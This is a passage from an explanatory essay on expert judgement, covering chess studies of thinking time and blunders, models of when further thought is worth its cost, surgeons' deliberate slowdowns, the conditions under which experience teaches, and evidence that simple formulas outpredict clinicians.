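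The laboratory players may have failed to improve at evaluation because they had little left to learn about it. Van Opheusden and colleagues also studied 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games of a mobile version in their own time. As these players gained experience, they too planned further ahead and overlooked less, but their evaluation also improved, from a lower starting level than the laboratory players had. The researchers expect evaluation to matter more in chess, where players need years to learn which features of a position are important.

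Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. With longer limits, their estimated planning depth increased but their play didn't improve. Based on the model, a possible explanation is that players overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. It is unclear why extra time would make people less attentive, and the researchers inferred both the deeper planning and the missed patterns from the same moves. Still, the result is a reason not to treat planning depth as a measure of how well someone decides.

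The estimated depths are also uncertain. The model fits people best when it plans four to six steps ahead, which is more than players report doing. The later steps in its plans are vague, and it often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. Adding a rule for stopping early lowered the estimated depths, but depth still increased with experience. The people in these experiments were learners with a few hours of practice, who may have had more to gain from planning than someone with 20 years of experience.

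### Taking thinking time away

If experts rely mainly on recognition, limiting their time should do them little harm. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall tested this in 1988 with three chess masters and three much weaker players. Each group played some games at an ordinary pace and others at blitz speed, with about five seconds per move. The weaker players' moves got worse at blitz speed, but the masters' did not.

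This is weak evidence because the study had only six players and relied on expert ratings to measure the quality of their moves. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) points out that those ratings showed no difference between the groups in the slower games, although masters should beat such opponents almost every time. Ratings that missed such a large difference in skill could also have missed a decline in the masters' play.

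Garry Kasparov played matches against four to eight masters or grandmasters simultaneously, which gave him much less time for each move than he had in a tournament. Gobet and Simon reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) that he performed only slightly below his usual level, and took this as evidence that recognition mattered more than look-ahead.

Kasparov's performance fell from about 2750 to 2646. Whether that is a small loss depends on the comparison. By the Elo formula, a player at his normal level would score about 65 points in 100 games against a player at the lower level. Vidulich and Tsang cite a calculation by van Harreveld and colleagues that the drop would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth. He would still have been stronger than nearly all other chess players, which is why Gobet and Simon could regard the drop as slight.

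The size of the drop is uncertain. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) added four more matches and gave Kasparov's median performance as 2682, but the middle half of his results covered a range of about 200 points. Kasparov could also study his opponents and work out lines of play before a match, then play those moves quickly at the board. A good performance with little time therefore doesn't prove that he was relying on recognition alone, because he could have done some of the planning at home.

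In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Burns analysed a much larger body of games, drawn from three samples of blitz tournaments. Each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Results in these tournaments accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, so the best players at slow chess are mostly the best at fast chess too. Burns also found that blitz narrowed the differences between players, though less among stronger ones, as one would expect if search contributes something to skill.

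This percentage would be just as high if everyone played 200 Elo points worse at blitz speed, because their order would stay the same. It therefore doesn't measure how much the players lost. Players also still do some searching in blitz. In a study by Chang and Lane that Vidulich and Tsang describe, blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spent considerable time on selected moves. Some of the skill that blitz measures may therefore be skill at searching quickly.

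### How large a loss is large

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared classical and rapid games between the same top grandmasters. The players had about three minutes per move on average in the classical games and less than 30 seconds in the rapid games, which came from six tournaments in Monaco. Chabris and Hearst counted a move as a blunder if a chess program judged it at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. Chabris and Hearst called this decline in play substantial and concluded that analysing ahead mattered more than Gobet and Simon had allowed.

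In his reply, Gobet agreed that less time makes play worse but disputed that the loss was large. With less than a sixth of the time, players made 36.5% more blunders, but this raised blunders as a share of all moves by only 0.183 percentage points. He argued that one would expect a bigger effect if search were the key to chess skill and players searched in proportion to the time they had. He also pointed out that nobody had reported how often weaker players blunder, so it was impossible to tell how much a 36.5% increase mattered.

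Gobet also objected that the statistical test Chabris and Hearst used assumes each move is independent of the others. One blunder can make another more likely, and a few players might have made most of the blunders. He also objected that the program could detect only gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players often lose through an accumulation of small errors.

The Monaco rapid games lasted about 49 moves for each side, according to *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010). At that length, the increase from 5.02 to 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves amounts to one extra blunder every five or six games. Researchers and grandmasters generally consider an advantage of one and a half pawns enough to win, so even an increase this small per move could change a noticeable number of results.

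The absolute figures also depend on the program. Jeremic and colleagues used a stronger one and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the same rapid games. That doesn't undermine the comparison between fast and slow games, because Chabris and Hearst used one program for both. The rate had fallen to 5.84 in the Monaco rapid games of 2002 to 2007. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that grandmasters had got used to playing faster after tournaments shortened their time limits in 2000. The later players also had higher ratings, so practice may not fully explain the drop.

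Vidulich and Tsang measured small errors as well as blunders. They compared the games of 20 grandmasters in the standard and blitz tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999, using 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. The standard games allowed about three minutes per move and the blitz games 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much each error lost, in pawns.

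The average loss per move nearly doubled, from 0.20 pawns in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. Errors became more common and larger. The data also provide the kind of yardstick Gobet wanted. In standard games that weren't drawn, winners lost 0.15 pawns per move and losers 0.39, a difference of 0.24. Blitz raised the average loss by 0.18 pawns, about three-quarters of that difference. The comparison is rough, because it selects the losers by their bad results, but an increase of that size is hard to call minor.

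Time limits can also force quick decisions within a slow game. Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches among seven players who were each champion at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. In the last five moves before this deadline, the average time per move fell below two minutes and errors increased. Right after the deadline, the players had more time again, slowed down and made far fewer errors.

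Earlier in those games, moves that took less than a minute were more accurate than slower ones, probably because the players moved quickly when the position was easy. Quick moves made with five minutes or less remaining were much worse than quick moves made with more time left. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) also links greater time pressure to worse moves, even after adjusting for the time spent on each move. It covers more than 80,000 moves for which professionals chose their own thinking time.

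### First ideas and final moves

Researchers can also keep the time limit the same and compare the first move a player thinks of with the move that player finally chooses. In a 2012 experiment that Vidulich and Tsang describe, Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in each of several tactical positions while thinking aloud. They used a chess program to rate both the first move each player mentioned and the final choice. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836.

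Both groups' final moves were significantly better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players were more willing to trust their first idea in easy positions, where they kept it 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker players. In difficult positions they changed their minds about as often as the weaker players did, keeping their first move 22% of the time, compared with 25%.

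Chassy and colleagues object that the first move a player mentions isn't necessarily an intuition. Players usually spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they begin to analyse moves. This problem doesn't always arise. In Gobet's transcript, the player rated 2001 named "the first move that comes to my mind" while still getting his bearings. But when it does arise, the first move has already benefited from some thought, so the improvement from a true first impression to a final choice would be larger than Moxley and colleagues measured.

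A second objection is that the experiment captured only a small part of chess skill. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variation in players' ratings and the quality of the final move for 15.2%, compared with 29.2% for final moves in Gobet's experiment. The positions were also all tactical, and players who know this have more reason to keep calculating than they would in a real game, where nobody tells them there is a tactic to find.

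*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* reports an experiment in which the less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. The gains that Moxley and colleagues found may therefore be smaller in positions that call for a long-term plan.

### What more search adds to skill

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Burns measured how much of the difference in skill between players comes from recognition and other fast processes, and it seems to be a great deal. Vidulich and Tsang measured how much worse a given grandmaster plays with less time, and found a substantial drop. Both findings can be true, because a grandmaster may beat an amateur at any speed, mainly through better recognition, and still need time to play their best.

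The returns from extra time appear to diminish. If errors rise by the same proportion each time thinking time halves, the increase is about 13% based on the blunder rates from Chabris and Hearst, and about 15% based on the average losses from Vidulich and Tsang. The two studies measured errors differently and compared only a few speeds, so the agreement may be partly luck. At these rates, a grandmaster would gain about as much, proportionally, from having 15 seconds per move instead of 7.5 as from having three minutes instead of 90 seconds.

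The benefit also varies between positions, which an average doesn't show. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12,000 moves in each of two positions that had come up repeatedly in online games. The games had nine time limits, the shortest giving each player one minute for the whole game. In one position, a chess engine chose the same move whether it looked one step ahead or 15. In the other, the deeper search led it to a different move, which improved the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

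Players with longer time limits spent more time on both positions, but they found better moves only in the second, and that improvement levelled off as the limits got longer. The weaker players gained most. The stronger players already made quite good moves at the shortest limit, though they too did better with more time. The researchers studied only two positions, and players chose their own time limits, so people who prefer fast games may differ from those who prefer slow ones. But the pattern fits what Moxley and colleagues found in easy and difficult positions.

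So for someone already skilled at chess, further search changes little on many moves. It helps most when the move a player would choose by recognition has a flaw that only look-ahead can reveal, like move A in the small tree. At the top level, such moves are common enough, and the mistakes serious enough, that lack of time makes play noticeably worse. Look-ahead may also be more valuable in chess than elsewhere, because a player can work out from the rules exactly what position each move will produce. A fire commander who looks several steps ahead has to guess what the fire will do at each one.

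## How experts decide when to stop thinking

Chess players have to choose which positions deserve more thought before they know what that thought will reveal. Theorists analyse this choice by treating thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks.

### What more thought is worth

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how an AI system should spend limited computing time. Under their rule, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out, the system keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and acts as soon as none does. For a single piece of thinking, the value of computation is

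expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the option now preferred − cost of thinking.

Suppose someone has to choose between option A, which is certainly worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. B is worth 9 on average, so the better choice without further thought is A. Now suppose that thinking would settle what B is worth. Half the time the answer is 14 and the person switches to B. The other half it is 4, and the person keeps A and gets 10. The expected value of choosing after thinking is therefore

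0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12,

which is 2 more than A is worth. Thinking pays if it costs less than 2.

If B could only be worth 9.5 or 8.5, its average would still be 9 and the person would still be unsure of its exact value. But A would be the better choice either way, so thinking about B wouldn't be worth any effort. For the same reason, a fire commander who would evacuate a building under either of two explanations for the smoke doesn't need to work out which is right.

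Doubt about the preferred option can also make further thinking worthwhile. If B is certainly worth 9 and A is equally likely to be worth 12 or 8, A is the better choice at first because it is worth 10 on average. Half the time, thinking reveals that A is worth only 8, and the person gains 1 by switching to B. Thinking therefore adds 0.5 on average.

Thinking usually takes several steps, and the early ones may be worthless on their own. A chess player who works out only the first move of a sacrifice sees only the lost piece, because the benefit comes several moves later. Russell and Wefald therefore defined the value of a step as the improvement from taking it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the time and effort of all the steps. Calculating this value exactly requires comparing every possible train of thought, which can be harder than the original decision. *Computing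 the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that a good reasoner who tried to do this perfectly would probably end up worse off, reaching the same decision with more time and effort. People and machines therefore need a quick, rough way to judge whether more thinking is worthwhile.

### Choosing between habit and planning

Researchers have proposed two such signals for the choice between cached values and model-based planning, both meant to explain a set of experiments on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever. They deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the results of pressing.

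After moderate training, rats press much less once the food has lost its appeal. After extensive training they keep pressing, which suggests they now rely on a cached value. But long practice doesn't always produce a habit. Even after extensive training, rats that learned two actions for two different foods still adjusted their behaviour. So did rats approaching the food tray, the last step before the reward, though the evidence for this is weaker.

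In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain chooses between planning and cached values according to which gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Early in training this favors planning, because one new experience changes the animal's model of the task and therefore every value computed from it, while a cached value several steps from the reward needs many repetitions to catch up. Both estimates improve with practice, but each step of a planning search can add error that practice doesn't remove, whereas recalling a cached value adds none.

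In simulations, cached values eventually became more certain than planning for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but planning remained more certain for approaching the tray, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the animal had less experience with each, so the cached values stayed uncertain and planning continued to control its behavior.

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) proposed a signal based on time instead. They assumed that planning finds the exact value of an action but takes longer than habit. In their model, habit stores an average and a range of likely values for each action. If the ranges for the two best-looking actions overlap a lot, knowing the exact values could easily change the choice, as when B could be worth 14 or 4. The model compares the expected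 gain from knowing those values with the reward the animal would otherwise have earned while thinking. If a person normally earns 0.1 units of reward per second, an expected gain of 2 units justifies up to 20 seconds of thought. At 0.5 units per second, the same gain justifies only 4 seconds.

Practice narrows the ranges until they hardly overlap. Planning is then unlikely to be worth the effort, and habit takes over. If two actions are equally good, their ranges keep overlapping and the animal keeps planning, which would explain the behavior of the rats with two foods. The model also fits an older observation that rats at a maze junction often pause and look from one arm to the other before choosing, and do this much less once they know the maze well.

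A weakness of this model is that the signal to plan comes from the habit itself. When the driver who usually takes the bridge hears about the roadworks, planning becomes very useful. But the model still gives planning almost no value, because the news doesn't change the narrow ranges left by months of ordinary trips. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when someone is told about a change. An expert could have a similar problem if long experience with ordinary cases suppressed the thinking that would show that a new case was different.

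The two proposals can both be partly right, since a person might skip a long calculation because it would take too long or because the result would be unreliable. As described so far, both treat planning as all or nothing. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, extended the speed-accuracy trade-off to partial planning, in which the decision maker also chooses which lines to extend and when to stop.

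### Whether players think longer where it pays

Researchers had tested these ideas mainly with simple laboratory tasks. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) instead used 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. The time limits ranged from one minute per player for the whole game to 30 minutes plus 20 seconds per move.

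To measure the benefit of thinking in a position, the researchers had a chess engine choose a move after looking one step ahead and again after looking 15 steps ahead. They used the deeper search to evaluate both moves and converted the difference into a probability of winning. If both searches chose the same move, the benefit was zero. In one position with a large benefit, the shallow search chose to capture a pawn with Black's queen. The deeper search found that moving the queen away from the king would let White force checkmate by sacrificing a rook, and that Black could prevent this by offering to exchange queens.

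At all 11 time limits, players thought longer when thinking had a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The link was stronger in higher-rated players, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. Within a single player's game, the correlation between benefit and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the benefit explains little of why someone spends eight seconds on one move and 20 on the next.

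Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they do it, so the researchers also estimated how much a player could expect to gain, given how uncertain the values of the five most promising moves were. This estimate predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when the expected gain was high, even if the deeper search ended up choosing the same move as the shallow one. This is sensible, since thinking in the example with A and B is worth up to 2 even though it leaves the choice unchanged half the time. However, the researchers measured the uncertainty of each move using the deep search, which players didn't have.

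The study also measured how much using up time lowers a player's chance of winning. Among positions that were equally good on the board, the researchers compared how often players with different amounts of time left went on to win. The reduction grew faster than the time spent thinking, and it was larger for players who had less time left. Given these reductions, thinking time should rise with the benefit of thinking but level off as the benefit grows, and it did. Within a game, however, players didn't adjust to their remaining time as closely as the measured reductions implied they should.

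People also take longer over difficult choices in many other tasks, whether or not the extra time helps. Positions in which a deep search changes which move looks best are probably confusing, so players may have slowed down because they were confused, not because they sensed that more thought would help. Confusion might still be a good enough signal of when to keep thinking. Russek and colleagues claim only that players think for roughly as long as they would if they calculated whether more thought was worthwhile, not that they make this calculation.

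### Why slow moves are often worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* that professional chess players' slower moves tended to be worse than their faster ones, though one might expect the reverse if players spend their time where it helps most. They analysed more than 215,000 moves by players rated at least 2500, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because players often know the opening by heart. A move counted as good if it matched the best move according to a much stronger engine. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill or style between players couldn't explain the result.

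In classical games, which gave each player at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage-point lower chance of finding the best one. After the researchers adjusted for the time left on the clock, the number of positions the engine had to search, and how much better the best move was than the second best, the difference was still 1.8 points per minute. It was 11 points per minute in rapid games and 55 in blitz, where a minute is a large share of a player's total time. When the researchers sorted the moves in each format from fastest to slowest, quality fell steadily and by similar amounts in all three, so the pattern didn't come only from very quick, obvious moves.

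But the players chose how long to think, so the data can't show how thinking affected their moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grandmaster finds the best move in clear positions 80% of the time, with or without a long think. In unclear positions, the figure is 30% for an immediate move and 50% after ten minutes' thought. If the grandmaster sensibly moves quickly in clear positions and thinks for ten minutes in unclear ones, quick moves will succeed 80% of the time and slow ones only 50%, even though thinking improved the success rate in unclear positions and didn't lower it in clear ones.

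Adjusting for complexity would solve the problem only if the measures reflected what the player found unclear at that moment. The number of positions an engine searches is a poor guide to this. So is the gap in evaluation between the two best moves, which can be as large for an obvious recapture as for a hidden sacrifice.

The result held when Sunde and colleagues tried several other measures, including one based on Maia, a program trained to predict human moves without searching ahead. But the version of Maia they used imitates players rated about 1900, and what confuses those players may be clear to a grandmaster, or vice versa.

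The researchers think the most likely explanation is difficulty that the player feels and the engine doesn't measure. They relate it to a theory in which a person gathers evidence about each option and stops once one of them seems good enough. A person with strong evidence stops early and is usually right, while a person with weak evidence thinks for longer and is still more likely to be wrong, even though each extra minute helps a little. LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), the press release from Sunde's university, carries the headline "The faster the better" and quotes Sunde as saying that "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". This is misleading if taken to mean that the same player would have done better by moving sooner.

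Some of the long thinking may still have done harm. Sunde and colleagues cite a study by Greg Howard that found weaker players more prone to overthinking, and overthinking may also have hurt the four-in-a-row players who had longer time limits. Sunde and colleagues' own data show no clear difference between stronger and weaker professionals. The data also don't show whether a player talked himself out of a good move or never saw it.

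A quick move can also come from planning. Players can think during their opponent's turn, as Vidulich and Tsang point out. A player who has correctly predicted the opponent's move can reply at once with a move that took several minutes to find. If this happens often, some of the success of quick moves is due to planning. A player might also work out a sequence during one long think and then play the rest of it quickly. Sunde and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of earlier moves, and the result barely changed, but this doesn't show what players were doing during their opponent's turn.

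The size of the mistakes also matters. In the world championship games that Vidulich and Tsang studied, players made errors more often the longer they thought, but the errors were smaller. Errors in moves that took less than a minute were worth more than a pawn on average. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra time may have prevented worse mistakes. But here too, players chose how long to think, and they may have thought longest in positions where several moves were almost equally good and no error could be large.

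Grandmasters play worse when the rules give them less time, and such comparisons are better evidence of what thinking does. Even in the data from Sunde and colleagues, among players who spent the same time on a move, those with more time left on the clock did better. The findings from Lichess and the professional games are therefore compatible. Players think longer in positions where their first idea is more likely to be wrong, and they also make more mistakes in those positions.

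### Noticing that a case is not routine

All this assumes that something prompts the expert to start thinking. A chess player can pause to think before every move, but a surgeon makes small movements continuously, many of them automatic, and has to recognise when to stop relying on habit. The surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues call this "slowing down when you should".

For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons for an hour each and observed five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours across 29 cases. The surgeons moved from automatic mode into a more effortful state in four ways, ranging from stopping the operation altogether to what the researchers call "fine-tuning", attending to a minor problem while continuing to operate. Sometimes surgeons stayed in automatic mode when they should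 have left it. The researchers call this "drifting", and it led to errors and near misses.

Surgeons plan some of their slowdowns before the operation begins. *'Slowing Down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) gives examples such as tying the blood vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, a risky step in every thyroid operation, and dealing with an abnormality on a particular patient's scan. Surgeons also slow down in response to surprises, such as a tumour that turns out to be stuck to the tissue around it. They said that fatigue and confidence influenced their slowing down too.

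Planned pauses address the weakness in the habit-based signal because they happen even when everything feels normal, as when a surgeon decides in advance to slow down at the thyroid vessels. Unplanned pauses depend on the expert noticing that something doesn't fit, as the fire officer did when he ordered his crew out before the floor collapsed.

Not every profession seems to use both planned and unplanned pauses. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* studied radiologists examining outpatients and found no pauses planned beforehand. The radiologists usually slowed down after something unexpected, either a remark by the patient or an image that showed something unfamiliar or lacked something they had expected to see. Noticing an absence requires an expectation, so this kind of alertness depends on trained intuition.

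The evidence from surgery describes the skill but doesn't measure how much it helps. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, Moulton's team chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement. Without a comparison group of ordinary surgeons, the interviews can't show that slowing down distinguishes the best ones. Drifting is also easier to identify after something has gone wrong, because surgeons have little reason to remember the times they stayed in automatic mode without harm.

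In a later Moulton Lab project, ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 keyhole gallbladder removals thought aloud while watching edited videos of the operation. Because they all saw the same events, researchers could compare when each one became more careful. But a surgeon watching a video may notice a warning sign that they would miss while operating.

A surgeon who slows down isn't necessarily planning, and may just look more closely or ask a colleague.

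## Noisy outcomes: when experience teaches little and plans are unreliable

A surgeon must learn what a normal operation looks like before they can notice that one is going wrong. In some kinds of work, people learn such patterns well from experience, but in others they can practise for decades and still predict no better than a beginner, often without realising it.

### What experience can teach

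Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. By asking them about particular cases, researchers identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and taught them to new staff.

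Political experts did much worse in a study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He collected long-range forecasts of political and economic events and found that highly educated, experienced specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions that explain the difference. The environment must have high validity, meaning that it provides reliable cues, and people must have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A sick baby shows physical signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was infected. Someone who forecasts the state of a country ten years ahead has few reliable cues and waits ten years for a single result.

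An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, the best play often loses, but it reliably improves the odds, and players make enough decisions to learn this.

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which occupations show expertise. His favourable list included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. His unfavourable list included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some tasks but not others. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging unpaid customer bills but bad at judging signs of fraud.

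It therefore makes more sense to judge expertise by task than by profession. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can learn to value a company, because earnings and growth are good cues to what its shares should cost. Predicting how the share price will change is close to impossible, because the price already reflects what other skilled analysts know. The analyst may feel equally sure of both judgments.

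Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on feelings of confidence. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, which can be very well even when the information is flimsy.

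This complicates surgeons' accounts of slowing down. Experts can be good at noticing that a situation doesn't fit a familiar pattern, but they are much worse at telling which of their intuitions come from real learning. Kahneman and Klein think, though, that people in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to know the limits of what they can judge.

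### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives clear, prompt and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early 20th-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

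Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) generalize this distinction in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*. People get information in one setting and use it in another. The environment is kind when the two settings match closely and wicked when they don't. Managers, for example, see how the people they hire turn out, but not how the applicants they rejected would have done. A manager who hires only graduates of famous universities can't learn from those hires whether the university matters.

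Shop managers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because when an item sells out, the sales figures don't show how many more customers wanted it. Suppose demand for a coat is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 a month and the shop stocks 100. Sales will be 80, 100 or 100, an average of about 93, although average demand is 100. If the manager takes sales for demand and orders 93, average sales fall to about 89, which makes the next estimate worse. More months of experience won't correct the error. In experiments that Larrick and Feiler describe, people underestimated demand in this way even after training in the principles and when paid to be accurate.

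### How many outcomes a lesson takes

People learn slowly even from accurate feedback when luck strongly affects their results. Suppose someone's decisions succeed 55% of the time, while guessing would succeed 50%. Over n decisions, luck typically moves a guesser's success rate up or down by about 0.5/√n. After 100 decisions, that is 5 percentage points, as large as the skilled person's advantage.

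By the usual statistical standards, a test should report a difference that doesn't exist only 5% of the time, and should detect a real one 80% of the time. To tell 55% from 50%, this requires

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

independent outcomes. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards, 0.5 and 0.497 measure how much single outcomes vary at the two success rates, and 0.05 is the difference between the rates. Someone who makes one such decision a week needs 15 years to collect 780 outcomes. At one a month, it takes 65 years.

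Learning whether a particular cue matters takes even longer, because it requires comparing cases with and without the cue. If the success rates are 55% and 50%, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 cases in each group. Strong cues are far easier to learn. About a dozen outcomes are enough to tell a 90% success rate from 50%, so a nurse can learn an obvious sign of infection within an ordinary career.

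Small samples often mislead, although people can learn something useful without a researcher's standard of proof, and a hunch based on 20 cases may be better than none. Someone who is guessing, with a 50% chance of being right each time, has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 of 20 decisions right, which looks like talent. Someone with a true success rate of 55% has a 41% chance of getting no more than 10 right. Kahneman and Klein note that people who succeed by luck are prone to an illusion of skill, and they take many of their examples from the financial industry.

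One remedy is to combine many people's experience. If a hundred doctors each see ten relevant patients a year, together they produce 1,000 outcomes. Larrick and Feiler describe medical training as this kind of learning, since students learn from thousands of earlier studies before they treat anyone. Sharing experience isn't enough by itself, though. Doctors passed on bloodletting for centuries because it was the accepted treatment, even though it harmed patients.

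### Why simple formulas beat experts

A formula can combine past cases more consistently than a person can. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early example. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend after release. He chose 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1 and added them up. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

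Burgess compared his formula's predictions with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep the terms of his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for the formula. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the formula. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for every man.

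In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. The clinicians weren't necessarily relying on quick intuition. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines clinical judgement as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues at a case conference, so a clinician who thinks a case over at length is still using the less accurate method.

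*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) shows how much consistency contributes to accuracy. It compared 29 clinicians, who judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, with formulas that each imitated one clinician's judgments. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the judgments and the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across all 861 patients, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg built each formula from a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, 79% of the formulas were still more accurate.

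The improvement was small, from a correlation of 0.28 for the typical clinician to 0.31 for the typical formula. Goldberg's figures imply that applying the clinician's own weights consistently raised the correlation by about 0.07, while losing the clinician's valid insights that the weights didn't capture lowered it by about 0.05.

Averaging the judgements of all 29 clinicians gave 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did no better. Lapses that differ between clinicians largely cancel out in an average, which leaves little for a formula to remove. But averaging requires 29 people to judge every patient. A simple formula based on the patients' actual diagnoses, which added three test scales and subtracted two, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the most accurate clinician.

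The exact weights seem to matter little. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights outperformed real judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a university where the admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of only 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the same students. A formula explained four times as much of the variation, which implies a correlation of about 0.38. That still left about 86% of the variation unexplained, so a formula can beat the experts and still predict poorly.

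Later reviews mostly support Meehl. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. But *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of earlier reviews on predicting crime, found that 89% of the original studies had serious flaws and that many used legal or administrative decisions in place of expert judgement.

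Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, therefore included only studies that directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgement. They registered their methods in advance and analysed 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and this result held after the researchers accounted for study quality.

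Doctors' forecasts of how patients will fare are a partial exception. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies. A common measure is how often a method gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, while the median score was 0.73 for statistical models and 0.71 for clinicians. The models did better in 31 of 124 comparisons and the clinicians in 35, with no significant difference in the other 58.

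The models were better calibrated (when a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time), but only four studies compared calibration. Nearly all the studies in the review had a high risk of bias. Still, the near-tie fits Kahneman and Klein's view that medicine has fairly high validity. Doctors may also have noticed things about the patient that weren't entered into the model.

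Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when forecasts are judged by their average score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A forecaster who knows only the records does best, on average, by giving each prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending. Guessing higher for some and lower for others, with no further information, can only make the average score worse.

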